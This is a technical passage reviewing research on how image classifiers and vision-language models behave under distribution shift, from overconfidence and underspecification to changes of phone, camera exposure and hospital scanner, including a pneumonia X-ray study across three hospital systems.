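They also tested the construction on real classifiers, increasing α on images of random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median α was 8.1 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and 1.5 for networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Most of the resulting inputs were not valid images because they had pixel values above the maximum of 1. When the researchers clipped the values to between 0 and 1, at least 98.7% of the images still received over 95% confidence on each of four datasets. A network can therefore be very confident about a meaningless image within the valid pixel range, although these images were noise that had been scaled up to produce high confidence.

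On ordinary unfamiliar images, confidence was lower than on familiar ones but still too high. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 95% on its own test images and between 74% and 83% on house numbers, classrooms, other photographs and smoothed noise. Hein and colleagues then trained a network to give all categories equal probability on noise images and slightly altered versions of them. Its confidence on noise fell to 10%, the lowest possible with ten categories. It stayed at about 75% on classrooms and at 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related set with other categories. Low confidence on noise did not carry over to photographs that resembled the training images, and pictures from a new camera would also resemble them.

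### Drift towards the best constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards a single constant. This constant is close to the prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each label in the training set, so ten equally common categories would each get 10%. For a model trained to predict a number by minimising squared error, it is the average of the training labels.

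They trained models on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and tested them on shifted versions. Some shifts were artificial, such as added noise or blur, and others were natural, such as sketches instead of photographs or skin images from patients in another country. In one test, similar to the example of the firm with the studio cameras, they trained on product pictures of household objects and tested on ordinary photographs, clip art and artworks of the same kinds of objects.

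Researchers measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell its images from the training images. Their score was the average probability the classifier gave to the correct origin of the test images, which is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if it separates them perfectly. They then measured how far the model's predictions were from the best constant answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence for predicted probabilities and the squared difference for models trained with squared error. Predictions tended to be closer to the best constant answer on more unfamiliar test sets, across different network designs and loss functions.

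Their explanation starts from what happens inside a layer, which multiplies its incoming features φ by the weights W and adds the bias b:

Wφ + b

After training, the weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, those in which the features of the training images tend to lie. Suppose a unit has weights (2, 0). A familiar image with features (5, 1) gives 2 × 5 = 10, while an unfamiliar one with features (1, 5) gives only 2, even though the two feature vectors have the same length. Kang and colleagues measured the size of Wφ, the product of a layer's weights and its input features, in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the later layers, it shrank as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. As Wφ shrinks, the biases increasingly determine the output. When the researchers set the features of a late layer to 0, the output closely matched the best constant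 answer, meaning the best output for a network that must give the same one for every image. A larger network trained on ImageNet followed the same pattern on sketches and artistic renditions.

There were exceptions. When the researchers altered digits specifically to make the network misclassify them, the features grew and the predictions moved further from the constant answer. A network that estimated people's ages from their faces drifted as expected when the researchers blurred the pictures, but not when they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Its age estimates rose as they added more noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A noisier camera sensor also changes texture, and a network might respond to that change as if it were a feature of the subject.

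Their measurements also have limits. A test set can be easy to distinguish from the training set without being difficult to classify, for instance if it contains only one of the kinds of picture in the training set. The comparison also assumes that the mix of labels stays about the same. For the text dataset, they kept only the shifted examples that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection would probably bring predictions closer to the constant answer even without a shift.

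The best constant answer can be unsafe. If 2% of the patients in a training set had a disease, a detector that drifted toward it would give unfamiliar scans a risk near 2%, and with a decision threshold above that, it would report them all as healthy. Kang and colleagues show that the choice of training target affects what a network does on unfamiliar images. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for the correct category, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common categories, always naming the same one earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so declining is the best constant action. The network declined more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, because no training image was labelled "decline".

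### Why the two findings are compatible

Hein and colleagues keep an input's direction fixed and increase its size without limit. Kang and colleagues study images whose content changes while their pixel values stay in the usual range, and their formal analysis assumes that the input vector has a length of at most 1. The unit with weights (2, 0) can show both effects. The unfamiliar features (1, 5) produce an output of 2, well below the 10 from a familiar image, because their direction is different. Multiplying these features by ten, to (10, 50), raises the output to 20, since a large enough increase in size outweighs the effect of the change in direction.

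The two claims also differ in strength. The growth of confidence is a theorem about a limit, while the drift to a constant is a tendency that Kang and colleagues observed in averages over whole test sets. Individual unfamiliar images can still get confident predictions. Hein and colleagues found that confidence was lower on unfamiliar photographs than on familiar ones but still above 70%, which fits both findings.

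Images from a new camera can't approach the limit in the theorem because pixel values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to a fixed maximum, and a camera that makes every picture brighter soon reaches it. MRI is a partial exception. Its values have no standard scale, so a scanner could produce values several times larger than those in the training data unless the developers rescale them first.

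A new device usually changes the combination of features. A network's training set of studio pictures may include smooth metal and coarse, grainy fabric, but no metal covered in the grain of a phone's sensor. Every pixel value in the phone picture also occurs in the studio pictures. In such a case, neither the theorem nor the observed drift determines the prediction. The features may shrink, as with rotated digits, or the new texture may line up with a direction to which the network responds strongly, as with the faces that appeared older.

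### The dispute over the convex hull

If unfamiliarity has so little to do with the size of the input, it is less clear what counts as extrapolation. For a single number, extrapolation usually means going above the highest training value or below the lowest. The natural generalisation of this range to many dimensions is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines extrapolation as prediction outside this hull and argues that image models almost always extrapolate.

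The reason is the number of ways in which an image can be extreme. An image lies outside the hull exactly when some weighted sum of its pixels exceeds the same sum for every training image. One pixel brighter than it ever was in training is enough. With thousands of pixels, there are so many possible sums that a new image will almost certainly set a record in one of them. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull of N earlier points unless N exceeds about

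2^(d/2) / d

For d = 100 this is about 11 trillion points, and a small colour photograph has over 100,000 dimensions.

Real images are far from evenly spread, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three image datasets. The share of test images inside the hull fell rapidly towards 0 as they used larger patches of each image. Much the same happened with the internal features of a trained network. On ImageNet, 90% of test images were inside the hull with 10 randomly chosen features out of 512, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Since networks classify such images well, the researchers conclude that extrapolation in this sense "is not an indicator of generalization performances", and they call for better geometric definitions.

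Other papers report similar results. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that under this definition, high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when training and test data come from the same distribution. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) uses the hull to distinguish interpolation from extrapolation, but states that this method becomes useless when there are more dimensions than examples. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that all test images fall outside the hull, but describes the extent of this extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

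Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) write in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* that extrapolation is typically unreliable in neural networks and that developers should avoid it. This is compatible with the findings of Balestriero and colleagues because the two papers define extrapolation differently. Müller and colleagues mean prediction outside the support of the training distribution, whereas Balestriero and colleagues mean prediction outside the convex hull of the training set. A new picture from the old camera lies outside the hull, but it is usually still within the support.

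Their experiment also shows that networks can be unreliable on inputs inside the hull. They trained 100 small ReLU networks to answer 0 for the input 0 and 1 for the input 1, with no other training inputs. Every number between 0 and 1 is a weighted average of these two inputs and so lies inside their hull. All the networks learned the two answers, but they differed widely on the inputs in between, depending on the random seed that determined their initial weights. The networks agreed much better when the researchers added a little random noise to the inputs during training, which spread the support around the two points.

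Checking whether an image lies inside the convex hull of the training images is not a reliable test for covariate shift. The test counts new pictures from both the old camera and a new camera as extrapolation, though only the new camera involves a shift. It also counts an equal blend of two training photographs, one of a kettle and one of a chair, as interpolation, though no camera in normal use would produce that double exposure.

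The support is more relevant, but it is hard to apply to a network trained on a finite sample. Müller and colleagues observe that such a network cannot distinguish very improbable inputs from impossible ones, since neither will normally appear in its training data. They add that the support is precise only up to changes that the network ignores by design. If moving an object sideways never affects a network's output, its output for a moved object is still predictable even if no training picture had the object there. For a new camera, it is therefore more useful to ask whether its pictures differ from the training pictures in features that affect the network's output.

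### Equally accurate networks on a new camera

Networks from the same training procedure can respond to different features. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The developers then have no basis for choosing among them, and the one they get depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed.

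They tested this with networks that detect a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and differed only in their random seed. The networks performed almost identically on four camera types included in the training set. On a fifth type that was not included, they varied more in AUC and in calibration, which is how well the predicted risks matched the actual frequencies of disease. Their calibration curves were nearly the same on the four familiar cameras, so a check on those would not have revealed the difference.

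The scanner example can show how this happens. Let t be a device trace that is 0 in every image from scanner A and 1 in every image from scanner B. The correct log-odds of disease at score x are then

0.3x − 6t − 34.5

which is 0.3 (x − 115) for A and 0.3 (x − 135) for B. Suppose we fit a model of this form to images from A by gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times the feature that the weight multiplies. In every training image t is 0, so the weight on t never changes from its random initial value. If it starts at 0.5 in one run and −0.5 in another, the two models agree exactly on scanner A. For a patient with a score of 125 on scanner B, they give a 97% and a 92% chance of disease. The true figure is 5%.

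A real device changes many features at once, and the effects of their random weights can add up. If 100 features each went from 0 to 1 and their weights had a standard deviation of 0.5, the total shift in the log-odds would have a standard deviation of 5. Developers often use weight decay, which pulls unused weights towards 0. This would make the runs agree, but on the rule that ignores the traces, which is wrong for scanner B. Image networks are far from linear and often start from weights trained on other pictures, so the example illustrates only one way the seed can matter.

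D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. Their example of such a conflict is a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so any model that made the best use of those data would have relied on them, and retraining with another seed would reproduce the fault. With underspecification, some equally good models may work well on a new camera and others badly. A single network's result on a new device is therefore weak evidence of how another network from the same training procedure would perform, and developers need to test each retrained model on every device again.

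### What the training data cannot settle

Dakhmouche and Gorji choose among the infinitely many functions that fit the training data equally well by preferring those that satisfy simpler differential equations. They combined smaller networks of different depths into one, so that its parts would be more varied. This cut the average squared error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082 for a sine curve, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for tanh. Tanh levels off, and their standard network used sigmoid units, which also level off.

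Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises beyond its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This is plausible for exact values, as the straight line through 27 shows. It seems too strict for image classification, where a prediction can be correct even when the scores behind it are wrong.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, put a number on how little the training data may reveal. Suppose one of two functions generated n noisy examples, and we want to work out which. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the functions on the training range, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Whatever test we use, for at least one of the two functions the probability of identifying it correctly is no higher than

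Φ(√n ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is 0.01 and σ is 1, this limit is 52% for 100 examples and 69% for 10,000. With a million examples it is almost 100%, so a large enough dataset can reveal a small difference. But if the functions agree perfectly on the training inputs, ε is 0 and the limit stays at 50%, the same as tossing a coin. This is the situation of developers who have images only from scanner A and want to know whether the correct rule uses the device traces. The limit covers every criterion based on those images, including held-out accuracy and cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly hold back different parts of the training data for testing.

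Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on sin(x) between −π and π. Its error was 0.3% in that range and 156% between π and 3π. An identical network that received sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. The choice of features made a large difference, but one of those features was the target function itself. A certain polynomial of degree 9 differs from the sine by at most about 1% between −π and π. If that polynomial had been the true function, the second network's predictions beyond π would have been almost 100% wrong. The researchers report similar benefits from suitable features in four scientific fields, including work on tissue slides from several hospitals, but in each case someone had to supply the right assumption.

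Data from just outside the training range can replace some of that knowledge. Aguilar and colleagues consider two functions whose root-mean-square difference over the training range is ε. They show that if the functions move apart at a rate of at least r beyond the edge, their difference over a strip of width √3 ε/r is as large as over the whole training range. For ε = 0.01 and r = 1, the strip is only 0.017 wide. Detecting the difference still takes enough examples in the strip, and a collection of images has no single edge, so it is less clear which images count as just outside. For the two scanners, though, a few labelled images from B would help considerably to distinguish the two rules. A healthy patient with a score of 125 on that scanner is about 20 times as likely under the rule that uses the device traces as under the rule that ignores them.

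## Changing the phone or camera

Researchers studied camera changes before deep networks became standard for classifying images. In 2010, Kate Saenko and colleagues published the Office dataset, with pictures of 31 kinds of office objects from a shopping website, a DSLR and a webcam. It became a common test for methods that adapt a classifier to a new source of pictures. It is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how a camera affects a model, because its sources differ in more than the device. For example, the shopping website's pictures mostly show products on plain backgrounds, while the other two sources show objects in real surroundings.

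Later experiments keep the subject constant by photographing the same on-screen pictures with several phones, or with one camera at several settings. None of those described here trains a model on professional photographs and tests it on phone photographs of the same objects, so they provide only indirect evidence on the question facing the firm with the studio cameras.

### One model on five phones

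In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones (an iPhone XR, a Samsung Galaxy S10 and cheaper models from LG, HTC and Motorola) in front of a computer screen in a dark room. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks from five angles, and an app on each phone photographed them. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, then classified the photos. It had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and its weights stayed fixed. The researchers checked the answers by hand and accepted either label where two categories overlap, such as "wine bottle" and "red wine".

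Accuracy was similar on all five phones, between 59% and 64%, but the model was not always right about the same pictures. Cidon and colleagues call a picture unstable if the model gets it right on at least one phone and wrong on at least one other, and define instability as the share of such pictures. Pictures the model gets wrong on every phone do not count, because it is hard to say which of two wrong answers is worse. Instability across the five phones was 14–17%.

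Equal accuracy can hide instability between phones because the disagreements cancel out. Suppose someone photographs the same 1,000 pictures with two phones, and the model gets 75 right only on the first phone and a different 75 right only on the second. Its accuracy is the same on both phones, but 15% of the pictures are unstable.

With five phones, the model classifies each unstable picture correctly on between one and four of them. If instability is 15%, these pictures contribute between 3 and 12 percentage points to the average accuracy. With an average accuracy of 61%, the model would classify 49–58% of the pictures correctly on every phone and 27–36% incorrectly on every phone, so most of its errors would occur whichever phone took the photo. Instability also depends on the number of phones compared, since adding a sixth could raise it but never lower it. Any two of the five phones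 may disagree on fewer than 14% of the pictures.

Some instability occurs even with a single phone, though much less than between phones. The researchers took two photos of a water bottle about a second apart with the same Galaxy S10, without touching it. The photos looked identical, but the model classified one as "bubble" and the other as "water bottle". The model tended to have low confidence on unstable pictures, and its confidence was nearly the same whether it was right or wrong, so a small change was enough to change its answer. For a smaller group of pictures, it was very confident on one phone but not on another.

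### Compression, processing and hardware

To separate the causes, Cidon and colleagues took raw photos with the iPhone and the Galaxy S10, the only phones in the study that could save them, and converted each photo to several formats and quality levels. Across three JPEG quality levels, the average file size fell from 3.05 MB to 0.25 MB, but accuracy moved only from 54.0% to 54.5%, with the smallest files scoring highest. Even so, 7.6% of the photos were right at one quality level and wrong at another. This instability was 9.66% across four file formats (JPEG, PNG, WebP and HEIF).

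Phones do not give access to their complete image signal processor, so the researchers used Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick as stand-ins. Accuracy was 50.0% on Photoshop's versions of the photos and 54.8% on ImageMagick's, and instability was 14.11%. Because each photo had only two versions, we can calculate from these figures that about 9.5% of the photos were classified correctly only in the ImageMagick version and 4.7% only in the Photoshop version.

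Differences in processors and operating systems had almost no effect. The researchers sent identical image files to five other phones, each of which ran the model itself. Instability was 0.64%, apparently because two of the phones decoded JPEG files slightly differently, and it disappeared with PNG files.

These figures cannot be added up to explain the 14–17%, because the tests compared different numbers of versions and the same photos may be unstable in several of them. They do show that processing software alone can cause disagreements of about the same size. But most of the disagreement between the iPhone and the Galaxy S10 remained when Cidon and colleagues converted raw photos from both phones with the same program. Instability fell by only 11.5% on average compared with the phones' own JPEGs. Lenses, sensors and random noise still differed, and a phone may already have processed a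 file that it labels as raw.

### Training on one phone and testing on another

The MobileNetV2 in these tests had not been trained on pictures from any of the five phones. *HeteroSwitch* (Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2024) measured how a model trained on one phone's pictures performs on another's. The paper is about federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model without sending their pictures to a central server, so the makes of phone that take part determine the training distribution.

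The researchers used nine phones, with one high-end, one mid-range and one low-end model each from Samsung, LG and Google. Each phone stood on a tripod in a dark room and photographed a monitor that showed pictures from twelve ImageNet categories, including ambulances, accordions and Chihuahuas. The researchers trained a separate model on each phone's photos and tested each model on photos from all nine phones.

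Every model was most accurate on pictures from the phone it was trained on. On pictures from the other phones, accuracy fell by between 1.0% and 50.7%, with an average drop of 19.4%. The smallest drop was for a model trained on pictures from Google's Pixel 2 and tested on the Pixel 5. The largest was for a model trained on pictures from Samsung's Galaxy S9 and tested on the Galaxy S22, so phones from the same manufacturer did not always take similar pictures.

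Kim and colleagues do not say whether these losses are relative or in percentage points, but they are probably relative. Elsewhere in the paper they describe a rise in accuracy from 61.17% to 64.71% as 5.8%, which is the relative change. The difference matters for the largest loss, 50.7%. A model that scored 66% on its own phone would drop to 33% if the loss were relative, but to 15% if it were in percentage points, not far above the 8.3% expected from guessing among twelve categories.

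Swapping the training and test phones often changed the loss substantially. A model trained on the LG G7 lost 32.7% on the Pixel 5, while one trained on the Pixel 5 lost 20.0% on the G7. A model trained on the Galaxy S9 lost 50.7% on the S22, compared with 21.9% in the other direction. Kim and colleagues attribute this to large differences in sensors and processing. But the difference between two phones is the same size in both directions, so its size alone cannot explain the asymmetry.

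One possible reason is that the models learn different features. If phone A preserves fine texture and phone B smooths it away, a model trained on B has to rely on shapes, which A's pictures also contain. A model trained on A may rely on texture and fail on B. If so, losses should be larger when a model moves from a phone that captures more detail to one that captures less. The S9 and S22 do not obviously fit this pattern, since the S22 is newer and presumably has the better camera.

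The asymmetry may also come from how the losses are calculated. Each loss is relative to the model's accuracy on its own phone, and some phones may take pictures that are easier to classify. Suppose model A scores 80% on its own phone and 60% on phone B, while model B scores 65% on its own phone and 60% on phone A. The models do equally well on each other's phones, but A's loss is 25% and B's is 8%. The published losses do not include each model's accuracy on its own phone, so it is unclear how much of the asymmetry this explains.

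Kim and colleagues also trained a shared model with the nine phones represented in proportion to their market shares. The Galaxy S6 and S9 together had a 65% share, and the model was 3.2% to 16.9% less accurate on the other seven phones. It did worst on the S22, even though that phone had the third-largest share. In another test, they left one phone out of training at a time. Accuracy on the S9 fell when it was left out, but accuracy on each of three older phones, the S6, the Nexus 5X and the LG G4, often rose when that phone was left out.

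### Raw data, white balance and tone

Kim and colleagues found that models transferred worse between phones on raw data than on pictures processed by each manufacturer's software. The average loss on each phone ranged from 31.7% to 56.4% with raw data, compared with 13.3% to 33.6% with processed pictures. Although the manufacturers' software differs, steps such as white balance reduce the differences between sensors, so processed pictures differ less than raw data. Cidon and colleagues found a small benefit from raw photos, which is compatible with this result because they passed both phones' raw photos through the same program before the model received them.

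Kim and colleagues trained a model on pictures from one fixed processing pipeline, then left out or replaced a single step when processing the test pictures to see which steps matter most. Accuracy fell by 56.0% without white balance and by 49.2% without the tone curve.

Without white balance, the whole picture takes on a strong colour cast. The standard tone curve raises a brightness of 0.18 to about 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 1, so without it a mid-grey kettle becomes very dark. The results show how much the model depended on each step, but they overstate the harm from ordinary differences in how phones carry out that step, because no manufacturer would sell a phone that produced such pictures.

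### Why the two phone studies differ

In Cidon and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the worst phone was at most 8% lower, in relative terms, than on the best. Kim and colleagues found an average loss of 19.4%, partly because they made a different comparison. Each of their models had an advantage on the phone it was trained on, and the loss measures how much of that advantage disappeared on another phone. Cidon's network was trained on web photographs, so all five phones were new to it. Its accuracy ranged only from 59% to 64%, so no phone was much worse than the rest, but this range doesn't measure how much accuracy the network lost in moving from web photographs to phone photos of a screen.

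The training data probably matter too. ImageNet's photographs come from many cameras, so a network trained on them has already had to cope with different colours, tones and levels of noise. Kim's models were trained on a dataset that the researchers call compact, with twelve categories photographed on one phone. Without pre-training, nothing would have taught them to ignore that phone's colours. The researchers do not mention any pre-training, and their results suggest that there was none. A network trained on a mix of phones weighted by market share averaged 64% on twelve very different categories, which is low for a network pre-trained on ImageNet, and another network stayed at 8.33%, the accuracy of guessing.

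Both studies photographed a screen, which gives every phone the same subject but makes the scene less realistic. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) also used a screen in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, and caution that it may not reproduce how light interacts with real three-dimensional objects, which do not emit light. A screen is also flat and cannot match the range of brightness in a sunlit room, so it may hide differences between phones. On the other hand, its pixel grid can interfere with the sensor's grid and produce patterns that the real object would not. The pictures on the screen had also already been taken with another camera. The losses on real objects could therefore be larger or smaller than those measured.

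### Changing the light and the camera's settings

Baek and colleagues used a single camera and varied the light in the room and three exposure settings: the aperture, the shutter speed (how long light reaches the sensor) and the ISO value (how strongly the camera amplifies the signal). Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photos of 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 categories. The test photos cover 27 combinations of these settings, each with the ceiling lamps on and off, plus photos taken with automatic exposure.

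They tested eleven networks without further training. The table gives the percentage accuracy of six of them. The fourth row and the last two show foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images and used as a basis for many tasks.

| Network | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | All manual settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 |
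| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| DINOv2-b | 93.6 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 |

With automatic exposure, ResNet-50 lost 54 points of accuracy and DINOv2-g lost 10. The two networks had different training data, but DINOv2-g also has over 40 times as many parameters. SwinV2-B and DINOv2-b are almost the same size. DINOv2-b, which was trained on 142 million images, was less than 2 points more accurate than SwinV2-B on the original images but 14 points more accurate on the automatic-exposure photos. This supports the view that broad pre-training reduces the accuracy lost when the camera changes, although these two networks also differ in their training methods.

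Accuracy depended heavily on the camera settings. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 scored 79.0% on the five best manual settings and 4.5% on the five worst, some of which left hardly anything visible. Automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting for most networks. Baek and colleagues point out that manufacturers design automatic exposure to please people, and that the best photos for a model sometimes looked too bright to people. A bright screen in a dark room is also an unusual scene for an exposure meter, so automatic exposure could do better in ordinary use. Turning the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure, and by up to 18.2 points with fixed manual settings.

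### Simulated corruptions

Altering existing image files is much easier than taking new photos. ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark, adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to finished ImageNet pictures. A model's score on these corruptions does not necessarily predict how well it will cope with a real camera. Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further with AugMix and DeepAugment, two strong methods of digitally altering training pictures. Its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C but fell slightly on ImageNet-ES, from 50.4% to 49.1%. Training on real photos from their camera instead raised accuracy by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES and by only 0.8 on ImageNet-C.

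One reason may be that a simulated corruption starts from a well-exposed file. If software halves the brightness, the kettle and the noise both get darker, but the kettle's edges stay clear. In a real camera, less light means more noise relative to the signal, and too much light causes clipping.

Recent tests of vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, mostly rely on simulation. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on images altered in 49 ways, most of them at three strengths. Most of the reported results are averages over nine of the models. With unaltered images, these nine answered 85–91% of questions correctly on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images.

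Strong darkening reduced accuracy on MMBench by only 1.6 points on average, while a mild "glass blur", which scrambles pixels locally as if through frosted glass, reduced it by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from alterations such as resampling the image and bending it elastically. Exchanging the colour channels, which turns red objects into blue or green ones, reduced accuracy by 3.2 points. This is a small loss next to the 56.0% that Kim and colleagues measured without white balance, but their model was trained on twelve categories from one pipeline. The models tested on MMBench were trained on a vast range of pictures, and many of the questions may not depend on colour.

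Strong shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of photons, reduced accuracy in some model families, by 12.9 points for Gemma and 5.1 for Qwen. Such results also depend on the choice of questions. Removing the image reduced average accuracy by only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. A bad image lowers accuracy less when a model can often answer without seeing it, so robustness on MMMU-Pro would be weak evidence of robustness on a task such as recognising kettles.

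### Changed answers in recent vision-language models

Average accuracy can hide individual changes, as it did with the five phones. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) counted how often a small change in exposure altered a model's final answer. They made each image brighter or darker by 0.45 to 0.65 EV (37–57% more light or 27–36% less), so the altered images look almost the same as the originals. The questions came from the physics part of M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about diagrams and scenes.

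| Model | Accuracy on original images | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

These rates are high partly because Jung and colleagues drew 15 altered versions of every image, and the rates appear to be the share of questions for which at least one version changed the answer. If so, the chance that a single altered image changes GPT-5.5's answer is between 0.6% and 9.6%. A changed answer also need not be a new error, since a model can switch from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another. The two open models, though, were correct on only about 30% of the images that changed their answers.

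Chance may also have contributed to the results for the two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Such models can give different answers to the same question about the same image, so some answers might have changed even if the image had not been altered. Chance is unlikely to explain the results for Qwen and Gemma, because the researchers set them to choose the most probable word at every step. When the researchers repeated one full experiment, all 1,040 outputs were identical.

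Other small changes in the camera's processing affected the two open models about as much as exposure did. On a separate set of the physics questions, shifting the white balance changed 44.3% of Qwen's answers and 60.6% of Gemma's, saving the image twice as a JPEG changed 43.6% and 66.4%, and shifting the exposure changed 42.7% and 61.9%. Exposure changed fewer answers on questions about pictures of robots at work, 19.1% for Qwen and 26.3% for Gemma.

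Jung and colleagues found that the model often wrote the same text for the altered image as for the original until one word differed. At that point, the model had usually given two words similar probabilities. In one example, Qwen wrote "another" instead of "a" and went on to reach a different conclusion about what the robot should do next. A model that reasons in many steps has many such points at which a small change in the image can affect the answer.

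Processing removes the information needed to answer questions about some photos. *Allegory of the Cave* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which ordinary processing clips the bright parts of a lit sign and makes its text unreadable, although the raw data still contain the text. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on data derived from raw files answered 82.7% of the paper's test questions correctly, compared with 78.2% for the original model on ordinary pictures. The trained version also had 150,000 additional training examples and information about the camera's settings, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of the raw data.

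### Robots under changed exposure

A robot's mistakes affect what its camera sees next, so one wrong movement can lead to others. In *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and changed the light in the scene while keeping the camera's processing fixed. The model π0.5 completed 96.8% of the tasks in normal light, 59.6% in low light and 3.6% in extremely low light. It completed 76.0% with too much light and 21.8% with far too much. Another model, Qwen3-OFT, completed no tasks in extremely low light.

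These rates describe a camera that does not adapt to dimmer light, whereas a real camera would usually lengthen its exposure or amplify the signal. The images also came from a simulator, and the researchers had to reconstruct approximate raw data from its finished pictures. The test is still informative about cameras with fixed settings and about light levels outside the range a camera can compensate for.

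Liu and colleagues also varied one property of the picture at a time, and exposure had the greatest effect. The models tolerated mild noise once the picture was bright enough again, but their performance fell quickly from moderate noise onwards. Very low or very high contrast also caused sharp drops. Changes in colour had little effect on π0.5 and its relatives, and the researchers attribute this to the varied pictures in those models' training data. World-action models, which also predict how the scene will change, were more sensitive to colour and did better with warm colours than with cool ones. Reducing the number of brightness levels did the least harm. The vision-language-action models still worked well with three bits per colour channel (eight levels) but declined clearly at two bits (four levels).

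## Changing the hospital scanner or its software

Doctors cannot X-ray a patient five times just to compare machines, the way researchers can photograph one screen with five phones. So most hospital studies compare different patients on different machines. The patients, the machines and the way doctors label the images can all change at once, which makes it hard to say how much of a drop in performance comes from the machine.

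### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on the NIH images, one on Mount Sinai's and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table shows each network's AUC for detecting pneumonia, as a percentage.

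| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0 | 69.5 | 77.3 | 72.5 |
| Mount Sinai | 71.7 | 80.2 | 86.2 | 75.6 |
| Both | 73.3 | 80.5 | 93.1 | 81.5 |

The NIH network lost 5.5 points at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network lost 8.5 points at the NIH. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but with only 39 pneumonia cases there, the test could have missed a moderate loss.

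Part of each difference comes from the test images. The NIH images were harder even for the network trained on them, which reached only 75.0%. The Mount Sinai network was 3.3 points behind it on those images, much less than the 8.5-point difference. On Mount Sinai's images, the NIH network was 10.7 points behind the network trained there.

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 93.1% on the pooled test images, but only 73.3% and 80.5% on the two hospitals separately. This is possible because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. About nine in ten of the pooled pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, but only about a fifth of the other X-rays did. Zech and colleagues calculated that a program that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have an AUC of 86.1%.

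A network can do this if it can tell where an X-ray comes from. Another of their networks correctly identified the source of over 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai, and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right were strong clues, but the network could identify the source without them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in each NIH X-ray were each enough for the network to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

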